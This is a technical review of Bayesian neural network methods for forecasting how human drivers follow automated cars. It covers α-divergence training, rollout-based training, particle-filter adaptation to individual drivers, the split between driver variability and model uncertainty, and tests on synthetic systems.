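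Forecasts that respond to a planner's own plan help more in some situations than in others. Distelzweig and colleagues compared them with forecasts that did not depend on the plan, using simulated driving scored out of 100. On a set of generally difficult scenarios, the planner scored 0.14 points lower with responsive forecasts, which is practically no difference. On 30 lane-change scenarios, it scored 4.36 points higher with them, mostly because the car made better progress. Car-following behind an automated vehicle is more like the lane changes, because the follower's behaviour depends heavily on what the leader does.

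A stepwise forecast can still lead to less safe plans if the planner changes a plan without updating the forecast. To save time, INTERACT predicts how others will react to a few representative plans and then refines each plan without updating the prediction, so the refined plan relies on predicted reactions to a different plan. When Distelzweig and colleagues removed the penalty for straying from the original plan, the car made more progress, but its score for keeping a safe time to collision fell by 6.3 points on the difficult scenarios and 6.7 on the lane changes.

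*Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly that planners of this type may be too aggressive because they treat the automated car as acting and everyone else as adapting, and so count on others to yield. To address this, its method samples several possible reactions to each plan and estimates the collision risk across all of them. A BRNN supports the same approach because each rollout contains a different sampled follower.

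### What the order of events cannot fix

Hiding the future from the policy removes one source of false confidence, but another remains in the training data. Seff and colleagues state that they cannot claim to model causal relationships, because the recordings may contain influences that the model does not observe. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) makes the more general point that conditioning a forecast on an action does not by itself identify how the world would respond to an action that nobody took.

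In car-following, the problem could arise as follows. Suppose that 30% of followers are distracted, and that human leaders sometimes notice this in the mirror. They brake hard on 10% of occasions when the follower is distracted and on 40% when the follower is attentive. Among recorded cases of hard braking, the share with a distracted follower is

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.1}{0.3 \times 0.1 + 0.7 \times 0.4} \approx 10\%.$$

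A policy trained on these recordings would learn that followers usually respond well to hard braking. An automated leader that brakes without checking the mirror would have a distracted driver behind it 30% of the time, three times as often as the recordings imply. The policy would therefore overestimate how well followers respond to this leader, even though it received no information about the future.

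Traffic lights and queues can have a similar effect. When a human leader brakes for a red light, the follower can often see the light too and slows at almost the same moment. A policy that receives only gaps and speeds would fit this as a fast reaction to the leader. It would then predict an equally fast reaction when an automated leader brakes for something the follower cannot see, or for a false detection.

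Tolstaya and colleagues suggest first checking whether a planned trajectory is likely under the model, and Tang and colleagues recommend a detector for plans unlike those in the training data. Either check would flag a plan that human drivers rarely follow, but neither would correct the bias in the mirror example, where hard braking is common in the recordings. A better remedy is to collect data in which the leader's braking does not depend on the follower or on anything else the follower can see. The experiment in which 11 people followed an automated leader through the same speed programme comes close to this, though on a far smaller scale than highway recordings.

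## How the Bayesian network is trained and fitted to one driver

Training starts with a prior that allows each weight in the policy network a wide range of values, then uses recordings of drivers to narrow that prior to a posterior. Tang and colleagues cannot compute the posterior exactly, so they approximate it, which affects both how wide the forecasts are and how to interpret that width.

### An approximate posterior

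Bayes' rule gives the posterior over the weights $\mathcal{W}$ and the random input $z$:

$$p(\mathcal{W},z\mid\mathcal{D})=\frac{p(\mathcal{D}\mid\mathcal{W},z)\;p(\mathcal{W})\;p(z)}{p(\mathcal{D})}$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the training data and the priors $p(\mathcal{W})$ and $p(z)$ are bell curves, centred on zero. The numerator is easy to compute for any one network. The denominator averages the likelihood over every possible network, and that is out of reach. The car-following policy has three hidden layers of 50 units. If its input is ten states of three numbers each, plus $z$, it has about 6,800 weights, and trying just ten values of each would take $10^{6800}$ evaluations.

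Some sampling methods avoid the denominator by wandering through the space of weights and visiting probable regions more often. Researchers treat one of them, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, as the gold standard for small networks, but it is slow. Tang and colleagues instead follow Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2016), in *Learning and Policy Search in Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Bayesian Neural Networks*, the source of their BNN, and look for the best approximation of a simple form:

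$$q(\mathcal{W},z)=\mathcal{N}(z;\,m^z,v^z)\prod_{k}\mathcal{N}(w_k;\,m_k,v_k)$$

Each weight $w_k$ has its own independent Gaussian with mean $m_k$ and variance $v_k$, so training has to find about 13,600 numbers. A Gaussian that included how the weights vary together would need about 23 million more. The 2019 paper raises the factor for $z$ to the power of the number of training examples, probably because the parent model had one $z$ per example.

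The drawback is that $q$ has a single peak and no correlations between weights. The true posterior has many peaks, if only because swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves the network's output unchanged. With three layers of 50 units, each good setting of the weights has about $10^{193}$ equivalent copies. Losing these copies is harmless because they all give the same forecasts. But regions that are not copies of one another can give different forecasts, and *Connecting the Dots* (2024), a paper on sampling such networks, describes posteriors with many high-density regions separated by areas of low probability.

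### What alpha changes

Finding the best $q$ requires a measure of how far it is from the true posterior $p$. The α-divergence is a family of such measures:

$$D_\alpha[p\,\|\,q]=\frac{1}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}\left(1-\int p(\theta)^{\alpha}\,q(\theta)^{1-\alpha}\,d\theta\right)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the unknowns. The best $q$ covers all the peaks of $p$, including the regions between them where $p$ is low, when α is large and positive, but only the largest peak when α is very negative. As α approaches 0, the method becomes variational Bayes, the most common way of training a BNN.

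Minimising this divergence directly would require the posterior that nobody can compute. Hernández-Lobato, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Black-Box α-Divergence Minimization*, replaced it with an objective that needs only the likelihood of each training example:

$$E_\alpha(q)=-\log Z_q-\frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\,\mathbb{E}_{q}\!\left[\left(\frac{p(y_n\mid x_n,\mathcal{W},z)}{f(\mathcal{W})\,f(z)}\right)^{\!\alpha}\right]$$

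Lower values are better. In example $n$, the driver observed $x_n$ and did $y_n$. The factor $f$ is a Gaussian approximation to the average effect of one example on the posterior, so multiplying the prior by $N$ copies of $f$ gives $q$. Dividing by $f$ replaces an example's approximate contribution with its exact one. $Z_q$ is a normalising constant. The expectation has no formula, so the program estimates it by averaging over networks drawn from $q$, and adjusts the means and variances of $q$ by gradient descent.

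The effect of α comes from the order of averaging and taking logarithms. Suppose a follower has still not braked one second after the leader did. A sampled network that represents slow drivers well gives this a likelihood of 0.8, and one that represents quick drivers gives it 0.001. $q$ could instead concentrate on a compromise network that gives it 0.1. The scores below leave out the $f$ factors, and higher is better.

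| | Two specialists | One compromise |
|---|---|---|
| α near 0 (average of the logs) | −3.57 | −2.30 |
| α = 0.5 | −1.54 | −2.30 |
| α = 1 (log of the average) | −0.92 | −2.30 |

With α near 0, a single sampled network that gives a training example a tiny likelihood makes the score much worse, so $q$ shrinks towards networks that are tolerable for every driver. With α = 1, only some of the sampled networks need to explain each driver well. In this example, the specialist networks score better than the compromise once α exceeds about 0.25.

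The best value of α depends on the task. When Hernández-Lobato and colleagues trained networks to predict the efficiency of solar-cell molecules, α = 0.5 gave a higher average log likelihood (−0.74) than α = 1 (−0.93) or α near 0 (−1.39). On handwritten digits, α = −1 did best. Depeweg and colleagues recommended 0.5 as a balance between the two tendencies. Tang and colleagues chose α by validation and used 0.5 for the car-following data.

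Averaging over a finite number of sampled networks before taking the logarithm introduces a bias. Hernández-Lobato and colleagues measured this bias on a small housing dataset with α = 1, and the error in the gradient fell from 0.277 with one sample to 0.008 with ten. The likelihood of a 30-step trajectory varies much more between networks than the likelihood of a single number, so the BRNN probably needs far more than ten samples, and Tang and colleagues used 1,000.

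Changing α does not make the shape of $q$ more flexible. *Adversarial α-divergence Minimization for Bayesian Approximate Inference* (2019) lists as a limitation of the method that $q$ must belong to the exponential family, which includes Gaussians but excludes most distributions with several peaks.

### Training on whole rollouts

The simplest training method, which shows the policy ten recorded states and scores its forecast of the next action, barely penalises the small errors that add up once the policy takes its own predictions as input. If the policy makes the follower gain 0.02 m/s too much speed in each 0.2 s step, and the follower's displacement matches its speed, then after 30 steps the follower is 0.6 m/s too fast and 1.8 m too far forward.

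Tang and colleagues therefore train the policy and the dynamics together. The program runs a rollout from the start of a recorded trajectory, using the leader's recorded actions as its plan, and compares the predicted states with the recorded ones. It then uses backpropagation through time to compute how each weight affected the result at every step. The dynamics equations only add and subtract, so the gradient is easy to compute through them. The main drawback is the amount of computation, since each adjustment of the weights requires 7.5 million network evaluations (1,000 sampled networks × 250 trajectories in a batch × 30 steps).

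The objective stays almost the same, except that $p(y_n\mid\cdot)$ becomes the likelihood of a whole future trajectory. For each sampled network, the program estimates this likelihood in four stages:

1. The network returns a mean action from the latest ten states in the rollout.
2. The program adds the variance of the action noise $\epsilon$ to that of the dynamics noise $\omega$, which gives a Gaussian distribution for the next state. This is the prediction step of a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving system through noisy measurements.
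3. It evaluates that Gaussian at the recorded state.
4. It draws noise to produce one particular next state, and continues the rollout from there.

The estimate is the product of the 30 densities. Tang and colleagues admit that, for a single sampled network, the scheme "underestimates the propagation of variance through time". Stage 4 treats the drawn state as exact, so the next Gaussian includes only one step's noise. With fresh noise of 0.1 m/s per step, as in the earlier example, the speed should have a spread of about 0.55 m/s after 30 steps, but the Gaussian in stage 3 is still 0.1 m/s wide. If the recorded speed is 0.5 m/s from the centre, that distance lowers the log likelihood by 12.5, whereas with a Gaussian of the correct width it would lower it by about 0.4.

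Their remedy is to draw more samples. Many narrow Gaussians in different places add up to a wide one at any single step, but few rollouts stay close to the recording at all 30 steps, so this is slow. Training may also compensate by enlarging $\epsilon$ or the spread of the weights, which would make both harder to interpret.

The second discrepancy, which may be an advantage, is that the estimate by Tang and colleagues feeds the network its own predictions. When every state is on record, the exact probability of a trajectory under one fixed network is a product of one-step probabilities, each computed from recorded states. Because of this feedback, the estimate rewards something slightly different, namely rollouts that stay near the recording for 6 s. This is less faithful to Bayes' rule but closer to what a planner needs.

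### Adapting to the driver behind

The trained $q$ covers the drivers in the recordings. Once a particular person is following, the car can use that person's driving to narrow it. Tang and colleagues avoid gradient descent for this because nothing guarantees that it converges in the time available. They use a particle filter, which needs only one pass through the new data:

1. Draw $M$ networks from the current $q$, each with its own $\mathcal{W}$ and $z$.
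2. Run each network on the driver's recorded states over the last $u$ steps, and multiply the densities it gives to what the driver did next.
3. Divide each network's product by the total, so that the resulting weights $\beta_s$ sum to 1.
4. For every weight in the network, compute the $\beta$-weighted mean and variance, and use them as the new bell curve.

The second step uses recorded states as input, so this likelihood avoids the problem of the long rollouts. To limit overfitting to a few seconds of driving, the program adds extra measurement noise to the dynamics and updates only once every $u$ steps. In the highway tests, $u$ was 30 steps (6 s).

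The $\beta$ values can quickly become very unequal. If one network's density is 10% below another's at each step, then after 30 steps its weight is only 4% as large. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size, $1/\sum_s\beta_s^2$. Suppose three networks end up with weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The effective sample size is

$$\frac{1}{0.7^2+0.2^2+0.1^2}=\frac{1}{0.54}\approx 1.85,$$

so the three networks carry about as much information as two equally weighted ones. Tang and colleagues note that a large BNN requires many samples, and they planned to reduce the number of weights that adapt.

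With so few effective samples, the refitted bell curves become too narrow. A network weight that had no influence on anything the driver did in those 6 s should keep its original distribution. But the weighted variance of the draws is, on average, only $1-\sum_s\beta_s^2$ times the variance of the distribution they came from. In this example the factor is 0.46, so a second update of the same kind would leave 21% of the original variance. The forecast would then show less uncertainty about how the driver brakes in an emergency, even though the car had observed only gentle following. With an effective sample size of 100, each update would remove only 1% of the variance.

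Refitting also discards structure that the weighted samples contain:

- **Several peaks.** Suppose the driver's behaviour is consistent with a weight near −1 or near +1, with equal probability. The refitted curve has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1, so 38% of new draws fall within 0.5 of zero, where no good network lies.
- **Correlations.** Suppose two weights affect the driver's braking only through their sum, and each starts with a standard deviation of 1. The sum then has a standard deviation of 1.41. If the observations fix the sum exactly, each weight still varies by 0.71, but a high value of one always accompanies a low value of the other. Independent bell curves lose that link, and the sum's standard deviation goes back up to 1.0. Most of what the car had learned is gone.

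Refitting helps because sampling from a smooth distribution produces new networks instead of many copies of one or two surviving networks. The initial $q$ has a single peak, so the first update often has no widely separated peaks to lose. Losing correlations between weights is probably the more common problem, since thousands of weights jointly determine two outputs.

Other approximate BNNs also have trouble with repeated updates. Pituk, Shirvaikar and Rainforth (2025), in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Actually Behave Like Bayesian Models?*, tested common training methods, including variational inference, on artificial regression tasks and real images. The models updated inconsistently and forgot old data as new data arrived. Pituk et al. did not test the particle filter with refitting, but that method too compresses everything learned so far into a simple distribution before each update.

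### Separating driver variability from model uncertainty

A forecast from sampled networks comes with a natural way to divide its variance. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, apply the law of total variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x)=\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_{q(\mathcal{W})}\big(\mathbb{E}[y\mid\mathcal{W},x]\big)}_{\text{model uncertainty}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(\mathcal{W})}\big[\mathrm{Var}(y\mid\mathcal{W},x)\big]}_{\text{driver variability}}$$

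The first term measures how much the networks' mean forecasts differ, and the second is the spread within each network's forecast, averaged over the networks. In the invented example below, three networks forecast a follower's deceleration in two situations.

| | Common situation | Rare situation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean forecasts (m/s²) | 4.9, 5.0, 5.1 | 3.2, 5.0, 6.8 |
| Standard deviation within each network | 1.5 | 0.3 |
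| Variance between networks | 0.01 | 2.16 |
| Average variance within networks | 2.25 | 0.09 |
| Total standard deviation | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The total variance is the same in both situations, but more recordings would help only in the rare one. The same formula works for a deep ensemble, which is a set of ordinary networks trained separately from different random starting points. *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) gives the total variance of an ensemble in an equivalent form.

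Variance is a poor summary when a forecast has two peaks, so Depeweg and colleagues also measure uncertainty with entropy. Model uncertainty is then the entropy of the combined forecast minus the average entropy of the individual networks' forecasts. This difference is the expected information about the weights from observing $y$, so it can also be used to choose which situations to record next.

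The formula is exact for any distribution $q$, but a poor $q$ can still divide the variance wrongly. Depeweg and colleagues found that training with α = 1 gave a division similar to that of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, whereas α = 0.5 and α = 0 did not. The car-following version of the BRNN uses α = 0.5, so its division may be inaccurate. *Mitigating the Effects of Non-Identifiability on Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) traces part of the problem to the model, because different combinations of weights and random inputs can fit the same data equally well. A network trained with independent Gaussians can reproduce its training data while dividing the uncertainty inaccurately, so a good log likelihood is not evidence that the two terms are right.

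In the parent model, every forecast draws a new $z$ from the prior, so $z$ counts as driver variability. In the BRNN, the shared $z$ is effectively another weight. If it is counted that way, the driver-variability term contains only $\epsilon$, and a driver who consistently brakes late would appear under model uncertainty, if at all.

### Are the sampled networks different drivers?

Each BRNN rollout uses one sampled network throughout, but interpreting each sample as a driver is open to a standard objection to Bayesian averaging. Minka (2002), in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, points out that the method assumes exactly one hypothesis produced all the data. The weights express only uncertainty about which hypothesis that was, and this uncertainty disappears as data accumulate. Even if two classifiers have error rates of 20% and 19.99%, the second eventually receives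 all the weight.

Suppose there are two policies, one for prompt drivers and one for late ones, and that each driver's trajectory is ten times more probable under the right policy than under the wrong one. A dataset contains 510 prompt drivers and 490 late ones. If a single policy must account for everyone, and both start out equally probable, the posterior odds in favour of the prompt policy are

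$$10^{510-490}=10^{20}\ \text{to}\ 1.$$

The posterior puts almost all its probability on every driver being prompt, although nearly half are late, and more data make it a worse description of the next driver. With 490 prompt drivers and 510 late ones, it would put just as much probability on every driver being late.

The textbook solution is a hierarchical model, which gives each driver $j$ a separate set of parameters drawn from a population:

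$$\theta_j\sim p(\theta\mid\phi),\qquad a_{j,i}\sim p(a\mid x_{j,i-m:i},\,\theta_j)$$

Here $\phi$ describes the population, for instance the share of late drivers. More data narrow the posterior over $\phi$ but don't reduce the variation between drivers. The forecast's uncertainty therefore separates into model uncertainty (doubt about $\phi$), variability between drivers (the spread of $\theta_j$), and variability within a driver (the randomness of $a$ given $\theta_j$). However, separate networks for 1,000 drivers would have 6.8 million weights. A smaller version would share the weights and give each driver a separate $z$, held fixed for that driver. The BRNN is already close to this design, but it gives all drivers the same $z$.

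Although the BRNN uses a shared policy, it can still treat drivers differently because its input includes the last 1.8 s of driving. If a follower is already slowing, this input gives some indication of what will happen in the next second. But 1.8 s of steady following reveals little about how a driver will brake in an emergency, which is when the planner needs the prediction.

A second reply changes the goal of training. McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, observe that Bayes' rule scores each parameter value separately and then averages the scores. They propose averaging the forecasts first and scoring the result. The two objectives, both of which $Q$ should minimise, differ only in the position of the logarithm:

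$$\text{Bayes:}\quad -\frac1n\sum_i\int\log p_\theta(x_i)\,dQ(\theta)+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\Pi)}{n}$$

$$\text{Predictive:}\quad -\frac1n\sum_i\log\int p_\theta(x_i)\,dQ(\theta)+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\Pi)}{n}$$

where $\Pi$ is the prior and KL measures how far $Q$ has moved from it. If one parameter value can explain all the data, both distributions narrow to it. Otherwise the predictive one settles on a mixture, in which each value's share reflects the fraction of the data it explains best. With the two driver policies, if the two kinds of trajectory are easy to tell apart, the shares would be close to 51% and 49%.

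In *Predictive variational inference* (2024), Lai and Yao develop a related method, which they call an implicit hierarchical expansion. Under certain conditions, the distribution it learns converges to the population distribution of the parameters, without needing a separate copy of the parameters for each individual. In *Predictive variational inference for flexible regression models* (2026), Kock, Sisson and colleagues show that for generalised linear models, one version of this method gives the same predictions as a mixture of experts, a model that blends several simpler ones, with weights that do not depend on the inputs. This would be a real restriction when modelling drivers, because people who follow at 10 m on a motorway are unlikely to be a random sample of all drivers.

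The third reply is that α-divergence training already does part of this. With many examples, each factor $f$ is nearly flat, so at α = 1 the objective is almost the predictive one. A simple case shows how much spread survives at other settings. Suppose each driver's acceleration differs from the average by a constant personal amount, with variance $s^2$ across drivers, and that fresh noise of known variance $\sigma^2$ comes on top at every step. The model has only one shared offset, and each training example is $T$ steps from one driver. Raising the likelihood to the power α widens its noise, so that the averaged forecast of a driver's mean acceleration has variance $v+\sigma^2/(\alpha T)$, where $v$ is the variance of $q$. The best fit matches this to the variance in the data, $s^2+\sigma^2/T$, which gives

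$$v=s^2-\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\left(\frac1\alpha-1\right)$$

or a value near zero if the right-hand side is negative. Let the standard deviation be 0.3 m/s² between drivers and 0.5 m/s² for the noise.

| Training | Spread of sampled "drivers" (m/s²) |
|---|---|
| Exact posterior, 1,000 drivers, 30 steps each | 0.003 |
| α near 0 | near 0 |
| α = 0.5, single steps | near 0 |
| α = 0.5, 30-step trajectories | 0.29 |
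| α = 1 | 0.30 |

Besides limiting the build-up of errors, training on whole trajectories at α = 0.5 can therefore preserve differences between drivers that single-step training would erase. The real BRNN has thousands of weights and a rough likelihood, so the calculation's numbers do not apply to it. But the calculation suggests that treating its samples as different drivers is more defensible than the theory of exact posteriors implies.

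Hernández-Lobato and colleagues expected $q$ to become very concentrated as data accumulate. If it instead stays wide because drivers differ, as this defence assumes, the term labelled model uncertainty in the variance formula mostly measures driver variability, and developers could not shrink it by collecting more recordings.

The adaptation step makes more sense if $q$ approximates the population of drivers, because using it as the prior for one new driver is then ordinary Bayesian reasoning. A true posterior over a single shared policy would be so narrow after training on a large dataset that 6 s of observation could hardly change it. Successful adaptation therefore depends on the training not being fully Bayesian.

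### How good are approximate posteriors?

Deep ensembles are the usual alternative to BNNs. In *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025) note that ensembles typically outperform BNNs but seem to have less theory behind them. They prove that an ensemble is equivalent to exact Bayesian averaging under a prior that is learned from the data and puts all its probability on the trained networks. The proof assumes that each member reaches the maximum of the likelihood. This gives ensembles more theoretical support, but such a prior excludes every network that training did not find.

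Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, tested whether an ensemble improves when each of its networks is made Bayesian. They trained 30 networks for each task, on images, text and molecules, and fitted approximate posteriors around each one. For single networks, the Bayesian versions predicted much better. SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the path of the weights late in training, had an average rank of 1.4 out of 5 on log likelihood, against 4.6 for a plain network. With 20 networks, the plain ensemble did better, ranking 2.2 against 3.1 for SWAG. The Bayesian ensembles did slightly better on data unlike the training set but were often less accurate on familiar data. That trade-off might be worthwhile for a car, because warnings matter most in unfamiliar situations.

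Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, argue that the weakness lies in the approximations, and that sampling the posterior is now practical. They start several sampling chains from networks that ordinary training has found, and the sampling takes about as long as the training did. On a small regression task about aerofoils, using three layers of 16 units, one chain of 1,000 samples matched an ensemble of 35 networks in less time. In an image network with 11 million weights, sampling improved the average log likelihood to −0.26, from −0.30 for an ensemble. The paper advocates sampling and draws partly on their own methods. They concede that nobody can guarantee that the chains have explored the whole posterior, and that a forecast can require up to 1,000 times as much computation as one from a single network.

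These findings conflict less than they seem to. Jordahn and colleagues mostly added simple approximations around each trained network, whereas Sommer and Rügamer used sampling to estimate the shape of the posterior. Neither study gives much support to the BRNN's use of independent Gaussians around a single solution. With about 6,800 weights, the BRNN is small enough for sampling, and it already runs many networks for every forecast, so the extra computation at run time would be modest. An ensemble would be even simpler to try. However, none of these comparisons involved driving or long rollouts, where errors feed back into the inputs.

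A better posterior would also not solve the problem of the two driver types. The members of an ordinary ensemble all train on the same mixture of drivers and differ only in their random starting points and the order of the data. With enough recordings, they would all make similar forecasts for the average driver, and none would represent the driver who brakes late.

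## Tests on artificial systems whose true behaviour is known

On a road, each driver meets each situation only once, so nobody can check directly whether a forecast has the right shape. In an artificial system, the experimenter writes the rule that produces the behaviour, and can run it thousands of times from the same starting point and compare the true distribution with the forecast. Knowing the true behaviour matters even more for separating driver variability from model uncertainty. As *Cooperative Variance Estimation and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) notes, existing datasets do not supply the true aleatoric uncertainty, which here is the driver variability, so only artificial datasets can show whether a method has estimated it correctly.

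Some artificial systems are simple enough for the experimenter to list every possible future. In *Flow Matching in Feature Space for Stochastic World Modeling* (2026), a square and a ball move inside a box, and at each wall an object either bounces normally or goes back the way it came, with equal probability. One measure is the distance from each prediction to the nearest possible future, which in car-following would help detect simulated drivers who behave unlike any real driver. Another is the distance from each possible future to the nearest prediction, which would help detect a forecast that omits drivers who brake late. Neither can be calculated from traffic recordings, because they don't show every possible future.

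### A random feedback gain

Tang and colleagues tested their method on a system with one variable before they applied it to traffic:

$$x_{i+1}=x_i-\gamma\,S(\kappa_i)\,x_i,\qquad \kappa_{i+1}=\kappa_i+\zeta_i$$

The variable $x$ starts at 200 and shrinks towards zero. At each step it loses a fraction $\gamma S(\kappa_i)$ of its value, called the feedback gain, where $S(\kappa)=1/(1+e^{-\kappa})$ keeps the gain between 0 and the constant $\gamma$. Half of the trajectories draw their starting $\kappa$ from a bell curve centred on −1 and half from one centred on 1, both with a standard deviation of 0.6. After that, $\kappa$ changes at each step by a random amount $\zeta$ with a standard deviation of 0.2.

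Loosely, $x$ is an error that a driver corrects, and the two groups are weak and strong correctors. The paper gives no value for $\gamma$. If it were 0.5, $x$ would shrink by 13% per step for a trajectory at the centre of the weak group and by 37% for one at the centre of the strong group. After five steps, $x$ would be about 97 for the first and 21 for the second, and a forecast centred between these values would describe few trajectories well.

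Tang and colleagues generated 5,000 training trajectories of 15 steps. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 50 units on single steps, setting α to almost 0, to 0.5 and to 1.0, and then trained the full recurrent model with the best α. They used a GMM with 10 components for comparison. They judged the forecasts by log likelihood and by the KL divergence from the true distribution, which is the average log likelihood lost by using the forecast instead of the truth.

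Among the networks trained on single steps, only the one with α = 1.0 recovered the two peaks. It also had the best log likelihood and KL divergence. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which single-step training erased the differences between drivers at α = 0.5 but kept them at α = 1. Training on whole rollouts improved both measures further, especially at later steps, but made the first-step forecast somewhat worse. The paper presents these results only as graphs.

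The loss at the first step probably comes from the drift. The model uses one sampled policy for the whole rollout, while the true gain keeps changing. Averaged over 15 steps, $\kappa$ has a standard deviation of about 0.73 within each group, compared with 0.6 at the start. Policies sampled to suit the whole horizon therefore vary too much for the first step.

The GMM's failure is more surprising, since a mixture of bell curves can easily have two peaks. It may have failed because a GMM policy normally makes a fresh draw at every step. If each draw picked the weak or strong group at random, only one rollout in 16 would stay in the same group for the first five steps, and most would end up between the two. The difference in results may therefore come as much from keeping a sampled driver fixed as from the flexibility of neural networks.

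Knowing the true distribution helps because log likelihood alone can make a missing peak look unimportant. For the starting values of $\kappa$, a single bell curve with the correct mean and variance would have a log likelihood only about 0.09 lower per observation than the true two-peaked distribution, a difference that could easily go unnoticed on a modest set of recordings.

### Adapting to one of the two groups

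To test adaptation, Tang and colleagues generated new trajectories only from the group centred on −1. They updated the trained network nine times, each time on one new 30-step trajectory, and recorded the log likelihood of that trajectory's first 15 steps. They also scored the unadapted network for comparison. Over 50 repetitions of the procedure, the average log likelihood rose with successive updates, so the particle filter moved the network towards the new data.

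The task was fairly easy. Training had already included the weak group, so the filter only had to give more weight to behaviour in the training data. If the original forecast had been perfect, learning which group a trajectory came from could have raised its log likelihood by at most ln 2, or about 0.69, for the whole trajectory. Each new trajectory also had its own starting $\kappa$, so the network was adapting to a kind of driver, whereas an automated car has to adapt to one person. It is also unclear from the description whether the score was computed before or after the update on the same trajectory. If it was computed after, part of the gain would reflect data already used in the update.

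### Two-peaked and input-dependent noise

Depeweg and colleagues had already run similar tests on the parent model in their 2016 paper, using two artificial problems with a single input $x$ and output $y$. In the first, $y$ is $10\sin x$ or $10\cos x$ with equal probability, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. In the second, $y=7\sin x+3|\cos(x/2)|\,\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise, so the spread of $y$ depends on $x$. They trained networks with two layers of 50 units, using 2,500 points for the first problem and 1,000 for the second. To make the task harder, they kept the distribution of each example's random input $z$ at its prior instead of fitting it.

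The first row of the table gives the best average scores that any forecast could reach on inputs spread evenly over the training range, calculated from the known rules. A forecast can score slightly better by chance on a finite test set.

| | Two peaks: error | Two peaks: log likelihood | Varying noise: error | Varying noise: log likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 5.10 | −2.06 | 1.91 | −1.57 |
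| α near 0 | 5.12 | −3.05 | 1.88 | −2.05 |
| α = 0.5 | 5.14 | −2.10 | 1.89 | −1.78 |
| α = 1.0 | 5.15 | −2.11 | 1.94 | −1.98 |

The root-mean-square errors barely differ between methods. Setting α near 0 gives the lowest error in both problems, but the forecasts have the wrong shape. In the first problem, the log likelihood of −3.05 matches that of a single bell curve with a standard deviation of 5.1, so the network had merged the two peaks into one. In the second, it predicted nearly constant noise.

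With α at 0.5 or 1.0, the networks came within about 0.05 of the best possible score on the two-peaked problem. The problem with varying noise was harder. Depeweg and colleagues report that both settings captured the pattern, but α = 1.0 scored only about 0.09 better than a bell curve of constant width would. The ranking of α settings also differs from the random-gain test, where α = 0.5 missed the two peaks. The shared $z$ in the later model is a plausible cause of this difference.

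### Simulated control problems

A planner needs a model that leads to good decisions, so Depeweg and colleagues also used their networks to choose actions. They trained each model on recorded transitions, used its rollouts to optimise a control policy, and ran that policy on the true system.

The first problem, Wet-Chicken, puts a canoeist on a river five units long that ends in a waterfall. The reward rises as the canoe nears the edge, but a canoe that goes over returns to the start. Close to the edge, the distribution of the next position therefore has two peaks, and the turbulence varies across the river. The models learned from 2,500 random transitions. The second problem used 40,000 sensor readings from a real gas turbine, but the "true" system was an ordinary neural network fitted to those readings. Some of that network's inputs were hidden from the models. The third problem used a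 public simulator of an industrial plant, and the models could observe five of its 27 internal variables.

| Average reward (higher is better) | Wet-Chicken | Gas turbine | Industrial simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network with added noise | −2.71 | −0.65 | −183.5 |
| Gaussian process | −3.05 | −0.64 | −285.2 |
| BNN, α near 0 | −2.67 | −0.45 | −180.2 |
| BNN, α = 0.5 | −2.37 | −0.41 | −174.2 |
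| BNN, α = 1.0 | −2.42 | −0.55 | −171.1 |
| Planning with the true dynamics | −2.34 | not available | −145.5 |

α = 0.5 gave the best policies for the canoe and the turbine. For the canoe, it came close to planning with the true dynamics. α = 1.0 did best on the industrial simulator, but each figure averages only five runs, and the difference of 3.1 is little more than its standard error of about 2.4. Even there, the best learned model remained far from what the true dynamics allowed.

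The canoe results also show why average error is a poor guide for planning. The ordinary network had the lowest squared error of all the models, 1.29 against 1.35 for α = 0.5, but a much worse log likelihood (−1.76 against −1.06) and a worse policy. When the canoe could end up either just above the waterfall or back at the start, planning for the average of the two means planning for a position where the canoe will rarely be.

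In their 2017 follow-up, Depeweg and colleagues used uneven training data to test whether the networks' uncertainty estimates would show where data were lacking. With α = 1.0, the estimated model uncertainty was highest where the data were sparse, even though the noise was strong elsewhere. They then used the uncertainty estimates to choose new training points over 150 rounds. On the problem with varying noise, choosing by model uncertainty gave a log likelihood of −1.79, against −1.92 when choosing by total uncertainty. On the canoe problem, model uncertainty gave 1.18 and total uncertainty 0.57, and on the two-peaked problem the results were almost equal.

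Lower values of α made the networks attribute more of the spread to the random input, and the estimated model uncertainty vanished as α approached 0.

Underestimating model uncertainty is risky because an optimiser tends to exploit a model's errors. On the industrial simulator, a policy optimised without a penalty for uncertainty performed well in the learned model, but its true cost diverged from the predicted cost after about 20 of 100 steps. When Depeweg and colleagues penalised model uncertainty, the two costs stayed close and the true cost fell.

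### A better training score for a wrong answer

An artificial problem also lets researchers start training from the right answer. *Mitigating the Effects of Non-Identifiability on Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks* describes such a test on the two-peaked problem, using variational Bayes (α near 0). Some training runs began with the true weights, but in four of five generated datasets, the network with the best training score still gave substantial probability to outputs where there were no data. With recordings of real drivers, researchers would have had no true function to check the network against.

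A simplified version of the paper's smallest network shows how weights and random inputs can trade places. Suppose the true output is $x+z$, with a separate $z$ for each example. A network with a slope of 1.25 fits the training data equally well if it replaces each $z$ by $0.8z-0.2x$:

$$1.25\,(x+0.8z-0.2x)=x+z$$

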